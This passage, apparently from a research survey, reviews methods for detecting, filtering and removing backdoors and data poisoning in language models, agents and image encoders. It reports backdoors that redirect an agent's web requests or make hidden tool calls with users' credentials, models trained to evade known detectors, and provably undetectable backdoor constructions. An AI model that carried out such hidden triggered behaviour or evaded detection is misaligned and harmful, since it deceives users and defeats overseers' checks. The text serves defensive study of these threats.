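In all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test, the top-ranked token out of roughly 50,000 was part of the trigger. An early version of the score also flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with a different learning rate, but rescaling the changes removed both false alarms.

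The results come from one artificial task and models with about 360 million parameters, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. Khilar also reports that an attacker who knew the formula could train a model to defeat it without reducing attack success or accuracy on clean inputs. The method detects only a trace of the backdoor. The trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the weights the method reads to their original values.

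In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to summarise the weight changes as a one-page list of the tokens they affected most. A language model read this list and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The main backdoor made a small code-writing model send its web requests to a different address. This method flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones.

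If backdoors are rare, even a 2% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose someone screens 100,000 downloaded models, 100 of which have a backdoor. At Bulut's rates, about 85 of the backdoored models would set off an alarm, and so would nearly 2,200 clean ones. Only about 4% of the alarms would be real.

Reading the weights also worked no better than a test that runs the models and takes little compute. This test compared the original and fine-tuned models' next-token probabilities on six example tasks, without the trigger. From these, the same reader flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models. It also flagged 41 of 48 backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an unchanged model, where it had found none using the weight summary. Fine-tuning can evidently leave traces of a backdoor in a model's probabilities on ordinary input, even when its answers look normal.

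### Controls and published failures

In most of these tests, researchers compare a backdoored model with the original. A method could pass one by detecting that the model was trained on an unusual string, even if the string has no effect. To check for this, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

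Two apparent detections were false. In one, the method ranked the trigger just as high in the control model, where the trigger had no effect. Investigators therefore still have to test a suspicious string on the model.

The researchers also compared methods that use weights, activations or output probabilities on the same 4-billion-parameter model. The best one used weights, and in 11 of 12 settings its ten highest-ranked tokens included one that named the hidden behaviour. The researchers already knew which word to look for, so this result measures how useful the list is, not how often the method detects a backdoor. Changes to the backdoored model's training could hide the backdoor from some methods, and no method withstood both kinds of evasion they tried.

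Testers can fail to find a trigger even when they already know the hidden behaviour. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known behaviour and searched for what set it off. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Khilar's review of earlier work describes a public competition in which gradient-based searches recovered only about 16% of triggers, roughly what guessing sentences at random achieved. It also describes a detector that uses only a model's weights. The detector separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters (an AUC of 1.00), but at 7 billion its AUC was 0.65, compared with 0.5 for chance. Methods that work well on small models may therefore work less well on larger ones.

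### When there is no clean earlier model

The approaches differ in what a tester must have besides the suspect model.

| Study | What else the tester needs | Model size (parameters) | Result on backdoored models | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | A scoring rule for suspicious output | 270 million to 14 billion | Found 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A related clean model and ordinary prompts | 7 to 9 billion | Better ranking than chance for all 8 | Gives no verdict |
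| Khilar | The original model and six clean fine-tuned versions | About 360 million | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, after rescaling |
| Bulut | The original model, clean fine-tuned versions and a description of the task | 270 million | Found 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |

All four studies used backdoors added after pretraining. This matters most for the two that subtract the original model's weights. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the original model already has the backdoor, and the subtraction shows only what changed afterwards. Any fine-tuned versions of that model would inherit the backdoor.

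Comparing the finished model with an earlier checkpoint wouldn't necessarily help, because a checkpoint saved halfway through pretraining would already have learned from about half of the poisoned documents. Only the developer could train a version without the poisoned documents for comparison, and would have to know which documents to leave out.

Activation matching is the most promising comparison here because the second model doesn't have to be an ancestor of the suspect. In some tests, Haselhorst and colleagues used a model that was only from the same family as the suspect. If the suspect's pretraining data was poisoned, the tester would probably need a model from another developer. The two models would then disagree more for harmless reasons. The second model could also have the same backdoor if its developer collected the same web pages, and comparing the models may not reveal a trigger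 that both react to in the same way.

### Monitoring activations during use

A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations while the model processes an input. A linear probe gives each input the score $w^\top h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer and $w$ is a vector of weights learned from examples. A high score means the model may be about to misbehave.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of AI models, describes a 2024 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a probe on the Sleeper Agents models. They fitted the probe using examples that included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but it still achieved an AUC above 99%. This means that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

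However, a probe checks individual inputs rather than the model as a whole, so it has nothing to detect in a test without the trigger. After deployment, it might still stop a triggered request before the model acts, but this requires access to the model's activations, which users of an online service usually lack.

Rare triggers also make false alarms a problem. If one prompt in 10 million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for each prompt that contains the trigger. The probe's result also may not carry over to a weaker backdoor learned from a few web pages, because the Sleeper Agents models learned their behaviour from large amounts of fine-tuning data.

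*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined activations in more detail using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. The models had 1 and 8 billion parameters and switched from English to French or German when triggered. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. A feature that responded to the trigger also didn't necessarily control the change of language, so finding one doesn't show what the trigger does.

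### Detectors for image encoders

Many detectors for image classifiers search for a small change that makes the model put pictures of all kinds in one class. If a very small change is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. An image encoder outputs embeddings instead of classes, and the tester may not know what other developers will build on it.

DECREE, a detector published in 2023, adapts the idea to encoders and needs neither labels nor a downstream classifier. It searches for a small patch that gives unrelated pictures nearly the same embedding, and flags the encoder if the patch it finds is unusually small. In Carlini and Terzis's backdoored image-caption models, the patch gave unrelated pictures similar embeddings, which is the property DECREE looks for.

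This search seems less suited to triggers like CTRL's, a faint pattern spread across the whole picture, because there may be no small patch to find. Pictures with that trigger also don't form a separate group that a tester could look for.

### Backdoors that no test can find

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient test will find. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the proof covers two situations that differ in what the tester can see.

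In the black-box case, the tester can only send inputs and observe the outputs. The attacker modifies the model so that the backdoor activates only when an input contains a valid digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. To find such an input, a tester without the key would have to forge a signature. This method works for any kind of model, provided that forging signatures is as hard as cryptographers believe.

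In the white-box case, the tester can also inspect every parameter and all the training data. The guarantee here is stronger but applies to far fewer models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it covers only networks with a single layer of weights drawn at random from a known distribution. The attacker tampers with the random draw in a way that no efficient test can detect, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding a faint hidden pattern in noisy, high-dimensional data.

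*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the result to more realistic models, namely modern image classifiers. In a test on pictures of blood cells, the backdoor made the classifier label one chosen cell type as another 96% of the time, compared with 19% for a clean model, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 98%.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, go further for a large class of deep networks. Their backdoored models are so close in distribution to honestly trained ones that unlimited computing power wouldn't help. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is $\delta$, and a model is equally likely to come from either, a tester who inspects it can guess correctly with probability at most

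$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\delta}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.02$, that is 51%, barely better than chance. However, this backdoor gives the attacker a fairly specific ability, which is to find, for any input, a very different one that produces almost the same output. This isn't the same as making a language model run a chosen command.

In all these constructions, the attacker controls the training process or the parameters, as someone who publishes a ready-made model would. An attacker who can only post web pages lacks that control. In October 2026, Kaneko argued that a backdoor learned from poisoned data can't have the same cryptographic protection.

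Kaneko's argument concerns the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Training on a poisoned dataset produces a model that misbehaves on triggers and behaves normally on everything else. Checking whether the model misbehaves on an input therefore gives a prediction of whether the input is a trigger. Suppose that a share $p$ of inputs are triggers, and that the backdoor misses a fraction $a$ of them and goes off on a fraction $b$ of other inputs. The share of inputs for which the prediction is wrong is then at most

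$$pa + (1-p)b$$

If half the inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 10% of them and activates on 2% of the others, the error is at most 6%. The attacker's training procedure has therefore learned from labelled examples the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. The defender would fail only on rules that are too hard to learn, and the attacker can't install those either.

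Kaneko tested this by training a defender's model alongside each attacker's model, with equal numbers of examples. For the easier of the two number-list rules described earlier, the defenders' models classified 85% to 93% of new lists correctly, almost as many as the attackers' models did. For the harder rule, the defenders' models did no better than chance either.

The proof assumes that the secret rule influences training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. It excludes poisoned inputs designed around a secret key, as well as tampering with the parameters or the randomness of training. It is unclear whether the proof covers attacks on image encoders in which the attacker changes only pictures and there are no labels. The proof therefore doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker uses the methods it excludes.

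The hardest assumption for a deployer to meet is that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs. Someone who has those already knows, or strongly suspects, that the model has a backdoor. Kaneko states that the result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger.

One experiment tried to fill this gap by using an existing search method to generate likely triggers and checking each against the backdoored model. When the trigger consisted of one or two strings that had to appear together, the defender learned the rule from as few examples as with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs still had more than 5% error after 10,000 examples. The search was given the fixed sentence that the backdoor produced, which a deployer wouldn't normally know.

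## Screening data, repairing models and limiting the damage

A developer who trains a model can act much earlier than someone who only receives the finished version. The developer can remove suspicious examples, train in a way that makes triggers harder to learn, repair the model afterwards, and restrict what it can do once people use it. Researchers have tested the first three mostly on image models.

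### Finding poisoned images

*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced PatchSearch, which looks for small patches like those Saha and colleagues used. It first trains an encoder on the unfiltered images and sorts them into 1,000 clusters by their embeddings. For a given image, it finds the small square that most influences which cluster the image falls in. It then pastes that square onto 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the same cluster. A high count suggests a trigger, because ordinary content such as dog fur should move few images.

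To save time, PatchSearch scores two images from each cluster, drops the quarter of clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats until no clusters are left. It scores about 6% of the dataset this way. It then trains a separate classifier, using the 20 highest-scoring squares as examples, and runs it on every image. The developer deletes the images the classifier flags and trains a new encoder on the rest.

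With a BYOL encoder and about 650 poisoned images among 127,000, the classifier found 98% of the poisoned images. It deleted about 1,115 images in all, over 40% of them harmless. The dozen or so poisoned images that remained were too few to sustain the attack, and its success rate fell from 42.0% to 0.7%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, going from 66.5% to 66.4%.

PatchSearch has trouble with weak backdoors. When the attack worked on only 14.2% of test images, the encoder didn't respond to the patch strongly enough for the search to find it, so the researchers had to screen the data with a different encoder that was easier to poison. The method also assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the main object in the picture, so it would probably miss a faint pattern like CTRL's.

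### Finding poisoned image-caption pairs

Huang and colleagues look for outliers rather than a patch. They noticed that CLIP-style models place poisoned images close to one another but far from everything else. When a poisoned image appears in a random batch of 2,048 images from a dataset with 0.01% poison, it is the only one about four times in five. Its nearest neighbours in the batch are then distant clean images, so it is an outlier.

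One of their scores compares an image's isolation with that of its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $N_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ images nearest to image $q$, and $d_k$ is the distance from an image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The researchers used $k = 16$. If $d_k$ is 0.9 for the suspect image and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the score is 3, while an ordinary image scores about 1.

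With a ResNet-50 encoder and a patch trigger, a poisoned image scored higher than a clean one 99.9% of the time. The researchers then used a refined version of the score to delete the most isolated 10% of pairs and trained a new model on the rest. The attack success rate fell below 1% for most triggers, except for a photo filter (9.6%) and an attack that combined three triggers with different targets (15%).

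Zero-shot accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell by only about one percentage point at most, partly because many of the deleted pictures were useless anyway. Some were notices that an image was no longer available, still paired with the original caption.

Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four processors, but the researchers first had to train a model on it, which took about 100 GPU-hours. PatchSearch also requires training a model on the data first. Training a large model twice would be very expensive, but a developer can screen the data with a smaller model. Huang and colleagues recommend ResNet-50 for this because poison was easier to detect with it than with the transformer they tried.

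### A backdoor that nobody planted?

The same search turned up 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake in Conceptual Captions, all with an identical caption. Huang and colleagues suspected that these had accidentally created a backdoor. They used an optimisation method to construct a pattern that would make a model match any image to the cake caption. The pattern succeeded 92.4% of the time when pasted onto test images and tested on their own model. A second pattern succeeded 98.9% of the time on a publicly released model trained on Conceptual 12M.

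Such a method can sometimes find a pattern that fools a model with no backdoor, so the researchers repeated the search with "great white shark" as the target. The two resulting patterns succeeded only 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. This supports their explanation, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the cake search started from a real cake picture, while the shark searches started from random values.

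The finding also counts as a "backdoor" only in a loose sense. The model learned an unusually strong link between a picture of a cake and a correct description of it because the pair appeared hundreds of times. An attacker could exploit that link, but it isn't evidence that anyone has poisoned the dataset.

### Why 99% may not be enough

Suppose that 250 poisoned documents are enough to install a backdoor in a language model, as in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, and that a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents. If 250 reach the filter, two or three will remain in the training data, probably too few to have any effect. But if an attacker can get 25,000 to the filter, 250 will remain, enough to install the backdoor. At 1,680 tokens each, those 25,000 documents would make up only 0.016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's data before filtering.

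How much filtering helps depends on how the attacker gets examples into the dataset. Graf and colleagues estimated that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 planted comments into a dataset. An extra filter with 99% recall would raise that to between 10 and 100 million pages. That would be a serious obstacle, but less so for an attacker who can publish whole documents in bulk.

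The 99% is also an average over the poison used to test the filter. One attacker's documents tend to resemble one another, so the filter might catch nearly all of them or almost none. Every filter deletes some harmless text. If this one wrongly flagged 1% of a billion clean documents, it would delete ten million to catch 24,750 poisoned ones.

### A response that isn't in the data

Searching the training data for examples of a particular behaviour can fail to reveal poisoning that causes it. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Winter Soldier*, where models learned to give a secret response to a secret prompt even though neither appeared in the training data. The poisoned texts changed the models' parameters in roughly the same way that training on that prompt and response would have.

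The stated purpose of the poisoning was to let a dataset's owner prove that someone else had trained on it. The owner gives the suspect model the secret prompt and checks whether the tokens of the secret response, which the owner picked at random, are among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a model that had never trained on the dataset would pass this check about once in 2,460 tries for a given token, and about once in six million for two tokens in a row. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and four secrets of five tokens each, the probability of a result as strong as the observed one, had the model not trained on the dataset, was about $10^{-55}$. Less than 0.005% of the training tokens were poisoned, and benchmark scores didn't change significantly.

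Ordinary filtering would still have stopped this poison, because it looked like strings of unrelated words. A standard quality classifier marked every poisoned text as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues say that a perplexity filter would work too, but the average perplexity they report, 8.6, would be normal for readable prose, so the figure may be a logarithm. The secrets were only a few random tokens long, and the models had no post-training. The study therefore shows a gap in one kind of search, but doesn't show that an attacker could hide a complicated behaviour the same way.

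### Training that resists the trigger

Some defences leave the poisoned examples in place and try to stop the model from learning the trigger. i-CutMix, the simplest that Tejankar and colleagues tested, pastes a piece of one training image onto another. They think this pushes the encoder to use the whole picture instead of one small region. With a transformer encoder, it cut the attack success rate from 34.5% to 4.9% and raised clean accuracy from 70.6% to 75.6%. Pasting a plain black box instead gave almost no protection. With both PatchSearch and i-CutMix, the success rate was 0.4%, close to the 0.5% for a clean encoder trained without either.

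*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) proposed RoCLIP, a defence for models trained on captioned images. During some passes through the data, RoCLIP matches each image with the most similar caption in a large random pool instead of its own caption. A beach photograph with the trigger patch and a false caption about basketball will usually get a caption about something other than basketball, which weakens the link between the patch and the target. RoCLIP also alters the images and captions at random.

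On one million pairs, RoCLIP reduced the success rate of a patch backdoor from 78% to 0%. In a smaller test, the random alterations alone reduced the rate from 42.3% to 0.3%, so the caption pool may not be needed against this kind of trigger.

The same researchers later developed SafeCLIP, described in *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024). It first trains the image and text encoders separately, so that the model doesn't learn to match images with false captions. After one cautious pass over the matched pairs, SafeCLIP measures how similar each image is to its caption. It treats the most similar pairs as safe and trains on them in the usual way, while still training on the images and captions from the other pairs separately. The safe group grows a little after each pass through the data.

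In their tests, SafeCLIP kept the success rate of every backdoor at 5% or less, with average accuracy slightly above that of ordinary training. RoCLIP lowered average accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. The RoCLIP paper had reported gains of up to 10 points with trained classifiers, but in that paper RoCLIP replaced the captions in every third pass, whereas in these tests it replaced them in every second pass.

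Huang and colleagues tested both methods and their own filter against a wider range of triggers. The table gives attack success rates for ResNet-50 models trained on Conceptual Captions.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filtering, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Patch, only on images whose captions already named the target | 95.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% | 0.0% |
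| Photo filter | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Slight distortion of the whole image | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| Faint second picture over the image | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| One chosen image, no trigger | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| *Accuracy on clean images* | 16.2% to 17.1% | 12.2% to 15.2% | 16.7% to 17.6% | 15.8% to 16.7% |

The results confirm that both methods stop a simple patch and that SafeCLIP doesn't reduce accuracy, but they don't support the broader claims. When the trigger was a faint second picture, the attack's success rate against SafeCLIP was 53.6% here and 0.3% in its developers' test on the same dataset. The training settings and the wording of the false captions differed, and nobody has established which difference mattered. Huang and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, since they were comparing rival methods with their own.

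SafeCLIP treats a mismatch between an image and its caption as a warning sign. This makes it weak against an attacker who adds the trigger only to correctly captioned images, because they create no mismatch.

### Repairing an image model

Someone who downloads a poisoned model can't change how its developer trained it, but may be able to repair it. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, continued training poisoned models on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs, about 3% of the original amount, using a combined loss:

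$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$$

The first term is the usual loss that matches images with captions. The second compares each image and each caption with an altered copy of itself. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two terms. The method needs both terms, as results for a patch trigger show.

| Further training on clean pairs | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
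|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 19.1% |
| Matching images with captions | 99.8% | 18.5% |
| Comparing images with images and captions with captions | 0.9% | 13.1% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 18.1% |

Ordinary training on clean pairs left the backdoor almost intact, presumably because no clean picture contained the patch. Training that compared images only with themselves broke the link between patch and caption, but also damaged the correct links between other images and their captions.

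CleanCLIP needs a fair amount of clean data. After repair with 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch still worked on 53% of images. Bansal and colleagues also had to assume that their copy of Conceptual Captions was clean to begin with. Before repair, 75 poisoned pairs among three million were enough for the patch to work on 95.3% of images. This backdoor was stronger than the one Carlini and Terzis had found at that level, perhaps because Bansal and colleagues trained for about twice as many passes.

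A later evaluation of CleanCLIP was less favourable. In *CleanerCLIP*, Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024) poisoned OpenAI's CLIP model through further training. CleanCLIP reduced the success rate of a patch backdoor from 91.3% to 1.9%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 59.3% to 52.6%. In a similar test by Bansal and colleagues, accuracy had fallen by less than two points.

Xun and colleagues also tested the BadCLIP attack, which adapts the trigger so that the model places pictures carrying it among real pictures of the target instead of in a separate cluster. CleanCLIP works by breaking up such clusters, and BadCLIP still succeeded 69.9% of the time after that repair. Xun and colleagues' own method adds deliberately wrong captions as examples of what an image does not show, and it reduced the success rate to 17.9%, with accuracy at 51.3%.

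For encoders trained only on images, Saha and colleagues tried distillation, training a new encoder (the student) to copy the poisoned encoder's outputs on trusted images. None of those images contains the trigger, so the student never learns how the poisoned encoder responds to it. Tejankar and colleagues compared those results with PatchSearch's, using MoCo v2 encoders with 1% of the data poisoned.

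| Defence | Trusted images, as a share of the training data | False positives on marked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,683 | 50.1% |
| Distillation | 25% | 38 | 44.6% |
| Distillation | 10% | 45 | 38.3% |
| Distillation | 5% | 54 | 32.1% |
| PatchSearch | None | 50 | 49.4% |

A clean encoder gave about 23 false positives, so distillation removed nearly all of the backdoor even with few trusted images. But the student is trained only on those images, and with 5% of the data it lost more than a third of its accuracy. A developer with enough trusted images to avoid that loss might not have needed the untrusted ones. PatchSearch did better here, but unlike distillation, it requires the original training data and a patch-shaped trigger.

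Training the whole encoder on labelled images for a particular task can also help. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, training on 50,000 labelled images reduced every backdoor's success rate to below 0.2%. Tejankar and colleagues used only about 1,270 labelled images on a different kind of encoder, and the trigger still worked about 14% of the time.

### Removing unknown triggers from language models

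A developer who knows the trigger can repair the model fairly simply, by training it on text in which the trigger leads to a normal continuation. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked whether removing one known trigger would also disable others that the developer doesn't know about.

Researchers tested backdoor removal on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families. The backdoors made a model switch to French or German, write in a positive or negative tone, write in upper or lower case, or produce one of two fixed sentences. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time with 20 training updates on about 200 examples of its trigger followed by ordinary text.

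In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed letter case also suppressed the French one. Twenty updates on clean text without any trigger didn't suppress it, so the model hadn't simply forgotten it. The fixed sentences were much harder to remove and still appeared nearly every time after training aimed at the other kinds of backdoor.

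To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how much each removal changed the activations in every part of the network. For removals $i$ and $j$, with average changes $\bar{d}_i^{\,c}$ and $\bar{d}_j^{\,c}$ in component $c$, they calculated

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_c \left| \bar{d}_i^{\,c} - \bar{d}_j^{\,c} \right|$$

If one removal changed three components by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and another changed them by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the distance would be 0.3. Removing one backdoor tended to disable another when this distance was small, that is, when the two removals changed the same components by similar amounts.

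Bouger and colleagues propose a kind of defensive poisoning based on this result. A developer would plant several known backdoors during pretraining and later remove them, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoor too. The study by Huang, Puri and colleagues described earlier gives the idea some support, because planting and then removing a known backdoor eliminated most of the original backdoors in their agents.

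The proposal has had some testing on poisoned pretraining. The Gaperon models' developers planted the language-switching triggers during original pretraining, and the researchers found that removal could carry over between those backdoors and ones added later. In the other two families, all eight backdoors came from continued pretraining, where each accounted for 1% of the examples. That is thousands of times the share of poison in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model.

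More seriously, the method may fail on the kind of behaviour an attacker would choose. Fixed sentences survived it, and a command that an agent must issue exactly is more like a fixed sentence than a change of language. The researchers also tested models that simply continue text, so it is unknown whether the method would work on a finished assistant or agent. A developer couldn't check directly, because the attack success rate can't be measured without knowing the trigger.

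### Limits that don't depend on finding the backdoor

Developers can also assume that some backdoors will get through and prepare for them, for example by keeping provenance records, which list where each training document came from, when it was collected and which models were trained on it. A developer who learns that a website published poisoned text can then use these records to find other documents from the same source and identify the affected models, which still need repair or retraining.

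The harm a backdoored agent can cause depends heavily on what it is allowed to do. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the files, passwords and tools that its current task requires. The hidden tool call in *SilentCall* would have achieved little if the agent had lacked access to the user's credentials. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands, can also block access to other files and to unapproved internet addresses.

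These restrictions are weakest when the task needs broad access. The more successful trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiments appeared in requests to set up software, which often require an agent to download and install files. The sandbox has to allow this for the agent to do its job, so it may also allow the attacker's command.

Software can also pause an agent until a person approves risky actions, such as deleting files, making payments or sending data elsewhere. The software has to run outside the model, because a model with a backdoor can't be relied on to request approval. The person must also recognise a bad command, which is difficult when it resembles the ordinary ones around it. If the system requests approval too often, people may start to agree without reading.

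None of this prevents harm that comes from the model's answer itself. A user may copy code with a hidden security flaw from the sandbox into a product. An assistant needs no tools to give dangerous instructions or recommend one company's product over another's. An image encoder takes no actions, but a content filter built on it could let through any picture that carries the trigger.
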